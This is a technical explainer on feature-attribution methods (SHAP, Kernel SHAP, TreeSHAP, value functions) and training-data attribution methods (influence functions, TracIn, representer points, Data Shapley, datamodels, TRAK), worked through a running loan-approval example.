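$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

As in LIME, $z'$ is a list of yes/no entries, but 1 now means that a feature is known and 0 that it is unknown. The explanation is a starting value $\phi_0$ plus one number for each known feature. Lundberg and Lee called such methods additive feature attribution methods and asked which numbers a method of this kind ought to produce. (The same rule can divide a model's performance among its training examples, an idea known as Data Shapley.)

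### Three properties and a uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee proposed three properties. Local accuracy requires the explanation to add up to the model's output for the input in question:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i x'_i$$

where $x'$ is the yes/no list of the input itself. In the loan example, 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.25 + 0 is exactly 0.8. LIME's equal-weight sum came to 0.725.

Missingness says that a feature absent from the input's own list gets a score of zero:

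$$x'_i = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_i = 0$$

This property rarely matters, since the list of an ordinary input contains only 1s. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) themselves call it trivial in *Explainable AI for Trees*. The credit history gets zero because knowing it never changes the output, not because of this property.

Consistency compares two models, $f$ and $f'$. If a feature adds at least as much to every group in $f'$ as it does in $f$, its score must not be lower in $f'$:

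$$v_{f'}(T \cup \{i\}) - v_{f'}(T) \ge v_f(T \cup \{i\}) - v_f(T) \text{ for all } T \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_i(f') \ge \phi_i(f)$$

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, found that an existing method for decision trees violates this property even in a very small example. Model A gives a risk score of 80 to patients with both a fever and a cough, and 0 to everyone else. Model B is the same except that it adds 10 for a cough. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average score is 20 for Model A and 25 for Model B.

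The older Saabas method follows a patient down the tree and credits each change in the average score to the symptom tested at that point. Model A's tree tests for fever first, and model B's tests for cough first. For a patient with both symptoms, the method gives the cough 40 points in model A but only 25 in model B, although a cough counts for more in model B. The cough's Shapley value rises from 30 in model A to 35 in model B. The Saabas method goes wrong because it uses only one order of joining, the order in which the tree tests the features.

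Shapley values are not the only additive feature attribution method with all three properties, although Lundberg and Lee's theorem states that they are. Lundberg and Lee relied on a 1985 theorem by the economist Peyton Young that also required symmetry, which they argued was redundant in their setting. Sundararajan and Najmi gave a counterexample, and the loan model provides another. A method that always adds the features in the order J, S, H gives the job 0.2, the savings 0.4 and the credit history 0. These values add up correctly, and the method also satisfies missingness and consistency, but they aren't the Shapley values.

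*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025) proves the corrected theorem that, for a given value function, Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy local accuracy, missingness, consistency and symmetry. SHAP did not need to change, because Shapley values are already symmetric. But anyone with a reason to treat features unequally, such as knowing that one causes another, can now reject SHAP's scores without giving up any of the three properties Lundberg and Lee listed.

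The theorem should persuade us only to the extent that we want the properties it requires. Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along the straight line from a reference input to the input being explained, is also the only method that satisfies its own list of axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi compare it with Shapley values on a model that cubes the sum of two features. For the values 5 and 1, with zeros as the reference, the output is 216. Integrated Gradients divides it into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

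Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object to additivity in particular. Game theorists have described it as mathematically convenient, and without it other ways of dividing the total would be possible. Kumar and colleagues consider it natural for models that add up separate effects but not for others. For example, suppose a model multiplies three independent features that each average zero. If their values are 10, 1 and 0.1, the output is 1, and each feature gets one third despite the large differences in size. A defender could reply that the expected output stays at zero until all three are known, so none of them has a better claim than the others. Both sides are describing the same model correctly, and the axioms cannot show which description a user needs. (Other proofs set limits on what any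 attribution of this kind can reveal.)

### Kernel SHAP

The definition does not say how to compute the scores efficiently. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's weighted regression produces exact Shapley values if we drop the penalty on complexity and use a different kernel. A list $z'$ with $k$ known features out of $M$ gets the weight

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

The resulting method is called Kernel SHAP. When $k$ is 0 or $M$, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. The fitted sum therefore has to match the model exactly in those two cases, which guarantees local accuracy.

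Fitting a line yields an average over the orders in which features join because the number with the smallest total squared distance to a set of values is their mean. In the loan example, the two exact matches fix the starting value at 0.2 and require the three scores to add up to 0.6. The other six rows each have a weight of one third.

The two rows most informative about the job are the one with only the job and the one with everything except the job. In the first, the model returns 0.4, so the sum fits perfectly if $\phi_J$ is 0.2. In the second, the model returns 0.3 and the sum is $0.8 - \phi_J$, so it fits perfectly if $\phi_J$ is 0.5. The total squared error, $(\phi_J - 0.2)^2 + (\phi_J - 0.5)^2$, is smallest at the mean, 0.35. In the same way, the savings get the mean of 0.1 and 0.4, which is 0.25, and the credit history gets 0. These three means already add up to 0.6. If they did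 not, the regression would move all three by the same amount until they did.

With more features, groups of intermediate size also matter, and the kernel weights them so that the regression returns the Shapley average. Economists had published an equivalent result in 1988, which Lundberg and Lee discovered while writing their paper. Van Batenburg has since filled the gaps in their proof.

The SHAP kernel is symmetric, whereas LIME's gives more weight to inputs near the original. With ten features, a list with one or nine known features has a weight of 0.1, while a list with five has a weight of about 0.0014. An altered input that shares only one feature with the original therefore counts as much as one that differs from it in only one. SHAP is local in that it explains one prediction, but unlike LIME with a narrow kernel, it doesn't describe the model's behaviour near the input.

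The regression also needs fewer queries, because each query helps estimate every score. Lundberg and Lee tested this on two decision trees, one using ten features and the other using three out of a hundred. Kernel SHAP needed fewer queries than sampling the orders in which features join to reach similar accuracy, and the difference was largest when they added a penalty that favours short explanations. But the theorem linking the regression to Shapley values assumes no penalty, so the link is no longer exact when a user adds one.

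### The cost of exact values, and TreeSHAP

Computing exact Shapley values requires the value of every group of features, and $M$ features form $2^M$ groups. Each group's value is usually an average over many background cases, so thirty features and 100 background cases require more than 100 billion queries to the model. Computing Shapley values is NP-hard in general, meaning no fast solution is known, so a shortcut that works for every model is unlikely.

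Kernel SHAP therefore samples the groups, which introduces some error, so its scores can vary from run to run. In the 2019 paper, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that model-agnostic methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to compute precise scores for a kidney disease data set with 333 features and 10,745 patient visits.

TreeSHAP avoids the sampling but works only on decision trees and models built from them. It sends all the groups down each tree together. When a test uses a known feature, a group takes the branch that matches the person whose prediction we are explaining. When a test uses an unknown feature, the group takes both branches, weighted by how many training examples went each way. The algorithm records only what share of the groups of each size reaches each final branch, so it doesn't have to list the groups individually. This replaces the factor $2^M$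 in the running time with the square of the tree's depth. Lundberg and colleagues reported that explaining one prediction from a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

The result is exact and identical on every run. But TreeSHAP needs access to the tests inside the trees and the number of training examples that went down each branch, so it is not a black-box method. An outside auditor who can only query a lender's model has to use something like Kernel SHAP, even if the model consists of trees.

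The same speed makes it practical to calculate SHAP interaction values, which show joint effects separately instead of dividing them among the features. For the approved applicant, they are 0.2 for the job, 0.1 for the savings and 0.3 for the combination, the same as the terms of the lender's formula. The ordinary scores of 0.35 and 0.25 can't show that savings add little for an applicant without a job, because a model with no bonus that added 0.35 for a job and 0.25 for savings would produce the same scores.

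Deep SHAP is a fast, approximate version for neural networks. It calculates scores for small parts of a network and combines them layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi show that its scores can depend on how a developer arranged the calculation. For example, suppose a model multiplies three features that all equal 1, and the reference values are all 0. The Shapley value of each feature is one third. But if the network multiplies the first two features and then multiplies the result by the third, Deep SHAP gives them one quarter, one quarter and one half.

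### Choosing the background data

So far, an unknown feature has counted as absent, which compares the applicant with someone who has no job, no savings and a short credit history. SHAP more often fills in unknown features with values from a background dataset and averages the model's outputs. The choice of background data determines the starting value and can change every score.

| Background | Starting value | Job | Savings | Credit history |
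|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person with none of the three features | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 |
| All 80 past applicants | 0.425 | 0.2125 | 0.1625 | 0 |
| The 20 past applicants with both a job and savings | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows explain the same prediction by the same model. In the last row there is nothing to explain, because the applicant scores the same as everyone in the comparison group. Kumar and colleagues suggest reading SHAP scores as the answer to "why this output rather than that one?" They add that an average is a strange point of comparison, since there may be no case with that output; the lender's model, for example, never returns 0.425.

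The wrong background can hide why an applicant was refused. An applicant with a job but neither of the other two features scores 0.4. If the background is a person with none of the three, SHAP gives the job +0.2 and the other features zero, so the explanation contains nothing that counted against the applicant. If the background is an approved applicant with all three, SHAP gives the lack of savings −0.4 and the other features zero.

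Sundararajan and Najmi recommend using a single reference input for such cases, and suggest one that matches the applicant on anything the applicant cannot change, such as age, so that only changeable features can receive a score. They admit that the user must then choose the reference, and that sometimes no reference is clearly better than another. Even after choosing a population, users usually work with a sample from it, and a different sample gives somewhat different scores.

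### What does it mean not to know a feature?

A further choice arises when features are related. Suppose we know that an applicant has savings but treat the job as unknown. We could fill in the job from all past applicants, or only from those who also have savings. The interventional value function uses everyone, and the conditional value function uses only the cases that match what we know:

$$v_{\text{int}}(T) = E\bigl[f(x_T, X_{\bar{T}})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(T) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_T = x_T\bigr]$$

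Here $x_T$ contains the known features of the input being explained, $X$ is a random case from the background data, and $X_{\bar{T}}$ is the part of $X$ that fills in the unknown features.

Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent. The features are independent among the 80 past applicants, because there are ten applicants for each set of answers, so the loan example can't show the difference.

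*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a simpler case in which two yes/no features, A and B, always have the same value. Both are 1 for half of all people and 0 for the rest. The model returns A and ignores B, so its output for a person with A = 1 and B = 1 is 1.

| Known features | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
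| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

The two calculations differ only in the row for B. The interventional calculation sets B to 1 and draws A from everybody, so A is 1 half the time. The conditional calculation uses only people with B = 1, all of whom have A = 1. Under the interventional rule, A adds 0.5 whether it joins first or second and B adds nothing, so A gets 0.5 and B gets 0. Under the conditional rule, whichever feature joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25.

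Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function. Because that function is hard to estimate, they assumed in the calculation that features are independent, so Kernel SHAP computes interventional values instead. The original version of TreeSHAP uses the counts of training examples inside the tree, which reflect some of the connections between features, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it assigns zero to any feature the tree never tests. A later version uses background data and ignores these connections, as Kernel SHAP does. Two reports of "SHAP values" for the same tree model can therefore differ because they used different versions.

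### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was right and the definition wrong, because an explanation should show how a program's inputs affect its output. If we observe that B is 1, we can infer that A is also 1, but entering 1 for B doesn't change the value entered for A. The program's output depends only on the values entered, and in this model the value entered for B doesn't affect it. The argument doesn't depend on how A and B are related in the world.

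They also tested the interventional and conditional versions on linear models, and took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. The interventional scores came closer to this. That is weak evidence, because for a linear model this formula is the interventional Shapley value, so anyone who preferred the conditional version would reject it as the standard of comparison.

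Sundararajan and Najmi add practical objections to the conditional version. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven still had nonzero conditional scores. If a lender left out a feature it was required to exclude, such a score could lead an auditor to believe that the model used it.

Conditional scores are also fragile when features take many different values. If nobody else in the data has exactly the applicant's income, the applicant is the only case that matches on income. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data made every value unique, and all ten features then received identical scores. We can avoid this by counting similar cases as matches, but then the scores depend on how similar a case must be to count. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the many ways of applying the Shapley value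 make "the uniqueness result meaningless".

Kumar and colleagues describe another difficulty, that conditional scores depend on which features we choose to explain. Suppose the lender adds a question about savings accounts. Its answer always matches the answer about savings, and the model ignores it. With all 80 past applicants as background, the conditional score for savings falls from 0.1625 to 0.075, and the new feature also gets 0.075. The job's score rises from 0.2125 to 0.225, although neither the job nor the model has changed. Interventional scores would stay the same.

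The interventional version also has a serious problem. To find the value of B alone, it runs the model on people with B = 1 and A = 0, who don't exist. A real model has learned nothing about such people, and its output for them may be arbitrary. If we replace the model with one that returns B and ignores A, the output stays the same for every possible applicant, but the interventional scores switch from 0.5 for A and 0 for B to 0 for A and 0.5 for B. The conditional scores stay at 0.25 each. Janzing and colleagues would say that the explanation changed because the program did. Kumar and colleagues object that such explanations are highly sensitive to properties of a model that have nothing to do with what it learned from its data. They consider the choice between the two versions a catch-22 and doubt that Shapley values suit the task in general.

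Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue instead that each version suits a different purpose. In one of their two experiments, they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from the website LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their scores and set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. Chen and colleagues explain that this had to happen because their model was a logistic regression and they measured risk on the scale where it is linear. On that scale, a feature's interventional score is exactly the change produced by setting the feature to its average. The experiment therefore illustrates their point more than it tests it. The interventional version suits a refused applicant who wants to know what would change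 this lender's prediction, because changing a feature the model ignores would have no effect.

The other experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of these genes, and trained a model that tends to use one gene from a group of similar ones and ignore the rest. The conditional scores identified more of the 40 genes than the interventional scores did, because they gave some credit to genes that the model did not use but whose near-duplicates it did. This is useful to a biologist looking for genes to study, who wants to understand the disease rather than which near-duplicate the model used.

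Chen and colleagues also found that the biologist could instead use a different model, one that spreads weight over similar genes. Its interventional scores did about as well as the conditional scores. Training it took seconds, while preparing to compute the conditional scores took six hours. The researchers conclude that most uses of explainable AI call for explanations that are true to the model.

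The conditional version has an advantage in the search for proxies. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, without body mass index. Conditional scores still gave body mass index some importance, because it is related to the features the model used. If the omitted feature were ethnicity, such a score could alert an auditor to indirect discrimination. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this kind of score as misleading, so an auditor has to know which value function produced it. Chen and colleagues add that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also find proxies.

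A third approach uses knowledge of which features cause which. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes calculating the value of a group of features by imagining that we set them in the world and let the other features change as a result. If A causes B, setting B leaves A unchanged, so A gets 0.5 and B gets 0. If B causes A, setting B to 1 also makes A equal to 1, and each gets 0.25. The model and the data are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which answer is right. We have to know how the features affect one another, and nobody knows this for most lists of thirty features.

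## How training-data explanations work

Training-data explanations trace the applicant's score of 0.8 back to the 80 past applicants. The simplest method finds records similar to the applicant's. The others measure or estimate how each record affected the model.

### Nearest neighbours

For yes/no questions, we can measure how similar two applicants are by counting the answers they share. Raw texts and images are harder to compare, so developers usually compare the lists of numbers that a neural network computes just before its final layer. Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues compared these lists by straight-line distance, by the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) and by the cosine of the angle between them in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021).

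For a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, finding the neighbours of all 1,821 test sentences took about 0.2 seconds. Influence functions, described below, would have taken about six days, even when limited to the model's top five layers.

But Pezeshkpour and colleagues point out that a similar example may not have influenced the prediction. In the loan model, the ten past applicants who gave the same three answers are equally similar to the new one. A list of neighbours doesn't show that the two who defaulted lowered the score and the eight who repaid raised it. If the loan officer asks for more than ten, the list continues with people who differ in one answer and had no effect on the score of 0.8.

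Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, found the same problem in a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Many of the training 7s made the model less confident about a test image. The dot product of the pixels cannot show this, because no pixel value is negative and so every training 7 counts as support for calling the image a 7.

### Leave-one-out retraining

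The direct way to measure a training record's effect on a score is to retrain the model without that record. If we remove one of the two defaulters from the applicant's group, eight of the remaining nine repaid, and the score rises from 0.8 to 0.889. If we remove one of the eight repayers instead, the score falls to 0.778. Removing a defaulter therefore changes the score four times as much as removing a repayer. Removing any of the other seventy applicants does not change it.

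Leave-one-out retraining works on any model, because it needs only the training data, the training procedure and the ability to query the retrained model. It requires one training run per record, which is trivial for 80 loan records but not for a neural network with 50,000 training images.

Neural networks add a second difficulty because their training usually starts from random numbers and goes through the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. A model retrained without one record may differ from the original because of the missing record or because of chance. We can repeat the original run with the same random choices to measure the record's effect on this particular model, or average over many runs to measure its typical effect under the training procedure.

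Leave-one-out effects are also small when records resemble each other. Removing any one repayer lowers the applicant's score by 0.022, and the eight separate effects add up to 0.178. But removing all eight together would lower the score to 0. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, consider this a reason to prefer other measures, since deleting one of several copies may have no effect even if together they matter a great deal. Whether the objection applies depends on the purpose. The small effect is the right answer for someone who disputes a single record and wants to know what would happen without it.

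### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining the model. Statisticians developed the technique decades ago, and Koh and Liang adapted it to modern machine learning.

Training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$, the numbers it learns, to minimize the average loss. The loss $L(z, \theta)$ measures the model's error on a training example $z$. The loan model has eight parameters, one score for each set of answers. Let the loss for a past applicant be half the squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for repaid, 0 for defaulted). The average loss is then smallest when each score equals the share of applicants with those answers who repaid, so this is the same model as before.

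The gradient, written $\nabla$, is a list of slopes that shows how fast a quantity changes as we increase each parameter. At the lowest average loss, the gradient of that loss is zero, since otherwise a small change to the parameters would reduce the loss further. The Hessian, $H$, is a table of how fast each of those slopes changes as we increase each parameter. It describes how sharply the average loss curves around its lowest point.

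Instead of removing the example $z$, we first give it slightly more weight, by a small amount $\varepsilon$, and ask where the new lowest point would be:

$$\hat\theta_{\varepsilon} = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta) + \varepsilon\, L(z, \theta)$$

The extra term pushes the parameters in the direction that reduces the error on $z$. As they move, the average loss over all $n$ examples starts to push back. Close to the old lowest point, this opposing push is the Hessian multiplied by the distance moved. The parameters stop where the two balance:

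$$H\,(\hat\theta_{\varepsilon} - \hat\theta) \approx -\varepsilon\,\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat\theta_{\varepsilon} - \hat\theta \approx -\varepsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Multiplying by the inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ amounts to dividing by the curvature. Where the loss curves sharply, a small change in the parameters is enough to bring the total gradient back to zero. Koh and Liang describe this as the other training points' "resistance" to a change in $z$.

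The last step is to convert the change in the parameters into a change in the prediction $f(x)$, by multiplying it by the prediction's own gradient. Every example starts with a weight of $1/n$, so removing one corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$:

$$f_{-z}(x) - f(x) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta f(x)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

For the approved applicant, the prediction is simply the score for the group, so its gradient is 1. The loss gradient is the score minus the outcome, which is 0.8 for a defaulter and −0.2 for a repayer. The curvature is 10/80, or 0.125, because ten of the 80 records belong to this group. The estimated effect of removing a defaulter is therefore

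$$\frac{1}{80} \times \frac{1}{0.125} \times 0.8 = 0.08$$

and for a repayer the same calculation gives −0.02. The other seventy get zero, because their losses don't depend on this group's score.

The true changes were 0.089 and −0.022. If a defaulter has weight $w$, the group's score is $8/(9+w)$. The estimates are slightly off because the influence function assumes that the slope of this curve at full weight stays the same down to zero. The error shrinks as the group grows. With 800 repayers among 1,000 applicants, the estimated and true effects of removing one defaulter would both be 0.0008. The error grows when we remove several records at once. Removing both defaulters from the original group would raise the score by 0.2, to 1, but the two estimates add up to only 0.16.

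The two defaulters' influence estimates add up to 0.16 and the eight repayers' to −0.16, so the total is zero. This happens whenever training has minimized the loss, because the gradients of all the examples then cancel. Influence estimates are therefore not shares of the prediction, unlike SHAP scores, which add up to the difference between the prediction and a starting value.

The same method can estimate the effect of correcting a record instead of deleting it. Suppose the lender discovers that one of the two defaulters had repaid. The formula predicts that the score will rise by 0.1, from 0.8 to 0.9. The prediction is exact here, because nine of the ten borrowers are now repayers.

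The sign of an influence score means different things in different papers, so readers need to check which convention a paper uses. Koh and Liang calculate how giving a training example more weight changes the loss on a test case. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, explain that a positive score then marks a harmful example, because the example increases the error. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score instead means that the model would be less confident in its prediction without the example. By that convention, the repayers have positive scores and the defaulters have negative ones.

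### Influence functions on neural networks

The derivation assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the parameters, that it is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. A logistic regression can satisfy all three conditions. A neural network's loss has many low points, and developers often stop training before reaching any of them. The loss may then curve downwards in some directions, where the argument about opposing pushes fails.

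The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to the Hessian's diagonal so that the loss is treated as curving upwards in every direction. Zhu and Cangelosi also recommend replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which never has negative curvature. These changes make the calculation possible, but they don't restore the guarantee that the result approximates retraining, and tests on deep networks have often found poor agreement between the two.

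Wei and colleagues justify the influence formula differently, by showing that it also approximates their own test, which trains the finished model a little further. This derivation doesn't require the loss to be bowl-shaped or the model to have reached the lowest point of the loss, although it gains an extra term if the model hasn't reached that point. On this reading, an influence score for a neural network measures how sensitive the finished model is to an example, not what the example contributed during training.

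The Hessian is also very large, with $p^2$ entries for a model with $p$ parameters. Pezeshkpour and colleagues estimate that storing it for BERT, a 2018 language model, would take about 12 petabytes. Koh and Liang multiply the Hessian by a list of numbers without writing the Hessian out, which takes about as long as computing a gradient. They use these products to solve for $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta f(x)$ once per prediction, then take the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient.

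Zhu and Cangelosi describe two common ways of finding that solution. LiSSA starts with a rough answer and improves it step by step, using a small random batch of training examples each time, often for thousands of steps. EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and approximates its part of the Hessian by combining two much smaller tables, which are quick to invert. Zhu and Cangelosi consider EK-FAC more accurate for large models. A newer method, DataInf, has a direct formula for models fine-tuned with LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added parameters. Many researchers restrict the calculation to the network's last layer, which leaves out any influence that an example had through the earlier layers.

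### TracIn

Garima and colleagues' method, TracIn, traces the actual training run rather than a hypothetical one. Neural networks learn in small steps, each using one or a few examples to adjust the parameters. In principle, we could record the loss on a test case before and after every step and credit the change to the examples used in that step. The credits would add up exactly to the total fall in that loss over training.

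Suppose the lender had found the score for the applicant's group this way, starting from 0.5 with a step size of 0.1. Each repayer moves the score a tenth of the way towards 1, and each defaulter moves it a tenth of the way towards 0. At 0.5, either record moves the score by 0.05. At 0.8, a repayer adds 0.02 and a defaulter subtracts 0.08. If training ends at 0.8, all the moves add up to 0.3.

Every repayer gets credit for its own steps, so TracIn doesn't undervalue duplicates as leave-one-out retraining does. But the credits depend on how long training lasts. Once the score has settled around 0.8, further steps keep adding to the repayers' credit and to the defaulters' negative credit, even though the model is no longer improving.

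Measuring the loss at every step would require knowing the test case before training began. TracIn therefore estimates each change from gradients. If the gradients of the training example and the test case point in similar directions, a step that reduces the error on one also reduces it on the other. In practice, the method uses only checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters that developers save during training:

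$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(z, \theta_{t_i}) \cdot \nabla L(z', \theta_{t_i})$$

Here $z$ is the training example, $z'$ is the test case, and $\eta_i$ is the step size at checkpoint $i$. Garima and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. Proponents reduce the loss, so this sign convention is the reverse of Koh and Liang's, in which examples that reduce the loss have negative scores.

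The formula needs no Hessian and doesn't require training to have finished, but it assumes that the step size is constant between checkpoints and that training uses each example exactly once between them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy. The choice of checkpoints also affects the ranking. In an experiment with deliberately mislabelled photographs, the highest-ranked examples included more deer and frogs at an early checkpoint and more trucks at a later one. Garima and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling steadily, and warn that using the final model alone can give noisy scores.

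### Representer points

The last layer of a typical neural network is a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers have computed. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved that under certain conditions this layer's output is a sum of contributions from the training examples:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, h_i^\top h(x), \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_i}$$

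Here $s(x)$ is the raw score before the network converts it to a probability, and $h_i$ and $h(x)$ are the last-layer features of training example $i$ and of the input. Each contribution is the similarity between $h_i$ and $h(x)$ multiplied by a weight $\alpha_i$, which is large if the loss on the example still depends strongly on its score. Unlike a nearest-neighbour search, this method also measures how much each neighbour shaped the model and in which direction.

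The theorem requires a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared size of the last layer's weights and training that has reached a point where the gradient is zero. If a model doesn't meet these conditions, Yeh and colleagues fit a new last layer that has the penalty and imitates the original model's outputs. For one image classifier, this took less than a minute and the outputs matched almost perfectly. Garima and colleagues object that the explanation may still be unfaithful to the original model, because it describes the replacement.

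The penalty also affects the contributions. Applying a penalty of $\lambda = 0.0125$ to the loan model lowers the applicant's score from 0.8 to 0.67. Each repayer contributes 0.17 and each defaulter −0.33, for a total of 0.67. With a penalty twenty times smaller, the score is 0.79, but each repayer contributes 2.08 and each defaulter −7.92. A weak penalty keeps the replacement close to the model but explains the score as a difference between large contributions.

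Negative contributions can help explain a model's mistakes. Yeh and colleagues looked at a photograph of an antelope that a model had classified as a deer. The training images that counted most strongly against "antelope" showed antelopes together with other animals, and were labelled as the other animals. This suggests a labelling problem that the developers could fix.

An explanation of a large network's prediction may contain thousands of small contributions, which makes it hard to read. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) replaces the network's last layer with a support vector machine. This classifier's boundary depends only on the training examples closest to it or on its wrong side, so all other examples contribute exactly zero.

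### Data Shapley and datamodels

SHAP and LIME both switch features on and off. We can do the same with training records by training models on different subsets of the data.

In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) treat the training examples as the players in Shapley's game. The value of a group of examples is the performance of a model trained on that group alone, and an example's Data Shapley value is its share under Shapley's rule. Ghorbani and Zou require three of the four axioms (dummy, symmetry and additivity), which fix the values up to a constant multiple. Adding the fourth axiom, efficiency, fixes that multiple.

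Data Shapley usually measures performance on a whole test set, but its additivity property lets us apply it to a single prediction. For the loan applicant, we must first decide what the model returns when it has no records for the group. If it returns 0.5, the ten records share the remaining 0.3. Each repayer gets 0.093 and each defaulter −0.221. These values are larger in magnitude than the leave-one-out effects because a record that joins when there are few others changes the score much more than one that joins last.

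Exact values would require training on every subset. Ghorbani and Zou instead draw random orders of the examples. For each order, they add the examples one by one, retrain each time and stop once further examples hardly change the performance. The method can also value whole sources of data. With patient records from 22 British health centres, they found that the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. The likely reason, they suggest, is that age was the strongest predictor overall, but in Nottingham the patients with and without a diagnosis didn't differ significantly in age.

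Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, apply LIME's idea instead. They train many models on random subsets of the data, record each model's output for one input, and fit a weighted sum that predicts the output from the list of examples present:

$$g(S) = w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[i \in S]$$

The weight $w_i$ measures how much the output tends to change when example $i$ is in the subset $S$. As in LIME, the Lasso pushes most weights to zero. *DsDm* (2024) notes that with enough trained models the regression recovers the true weights of the best linear approximation, but that training them takes a lot of computation. For 50,000 training images, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data, at 17 seconds each. The same networks can be reused to explain any number of predictions.

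Datamodels can also show how fragile a prediction is. For half of the test images, Ilyas and colleagues could make the model misclassify the image by removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images, or 0.4% of the data. In the loan example, the lender would have to remove seven of the eight repayers from the training data before the model refused the applicant.

The table shows how much of the applicant's score each method attributes to a single record. A positive number means the record raised the score. For the datamodel row, we assume that each record has a 50% chance of being in a subset.

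| Method | Requirements besides the training data | One repayer | One defaulter | Sum for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | retraining and queries | 0.022 | −0.089 | 0 |
| Influence function | gradients and Hessian of the model | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0 |
| TracIn, starting from 0.5 | gradients at checkpoints, step sizes | depends on the run | depends on the run | 0.3 |
| Representer points, $\lambda = 0.0125$ | last-layer features, usually a new last layer | 0.17 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
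| Data Shapley, starting from 0.5 | retraining and queries | 0.093 | −0.221 | 0.3 |
| Datamodel | retraining and queries | 0.045 | −0.177 | about 0 |

Leave-one-out retraining, Data Shapley and datamodels are model-agnostic because they treat the training procedure as a black box. They would work on a decision tree, which has no gradients. But they have to retrain the model, which requires much more than the query access LIME needs. The other three methods use gradients instead of retraining, so they need access to the model's internals.

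The methods also measure different quantities. The datamodel's weights are about twice the leave-one-out effects because its subsets contain half the data, and each record has more influence when there are fewer records. A report that one past applicant "contributed 0.09" means little unless it names the method.

### TRAK

TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the same goal as datamodels but requires far fewer trained models. It treats a trained network as approximately linear in its parameters, which makes influence much simpler to calculate. The method computes a gradient for each training example and each test case, uses random projection to compress the gradients into short lists of numbers, and averages the results over several trained models. For $k$ models, $N$ training examples and $n$ test cases, *MAGIC* gives the total as $k(N+n)$ gradients, so explaining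 each additional prediction takes only $k$ more.

TRAK needs gradients, so it isn't model-agnostic. Yolcu and colleagues point out that both TRAK and datamodels explain what a learning algorithm tends to do with the data, rather than what one trained model does. Such explanations suit a lender deciding which records to use for the next model. An applicant asking about a past decision needs an explanation of the model that made it.

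### Exact influence for a single training run

*MAGIC* presents a method of the same name that explains one specific model. The method fixes every random choice in training, so that the final model depends only on the weights given to the examples. It then works backwards from the final prediction through the many small calculations that make up training. At each step, it calculates how a small change in the weight of each example used there would change the prediction. This gives the exact influence function for that run, without using an inverse Hessian or assuming that training reached a minimum of the loss.

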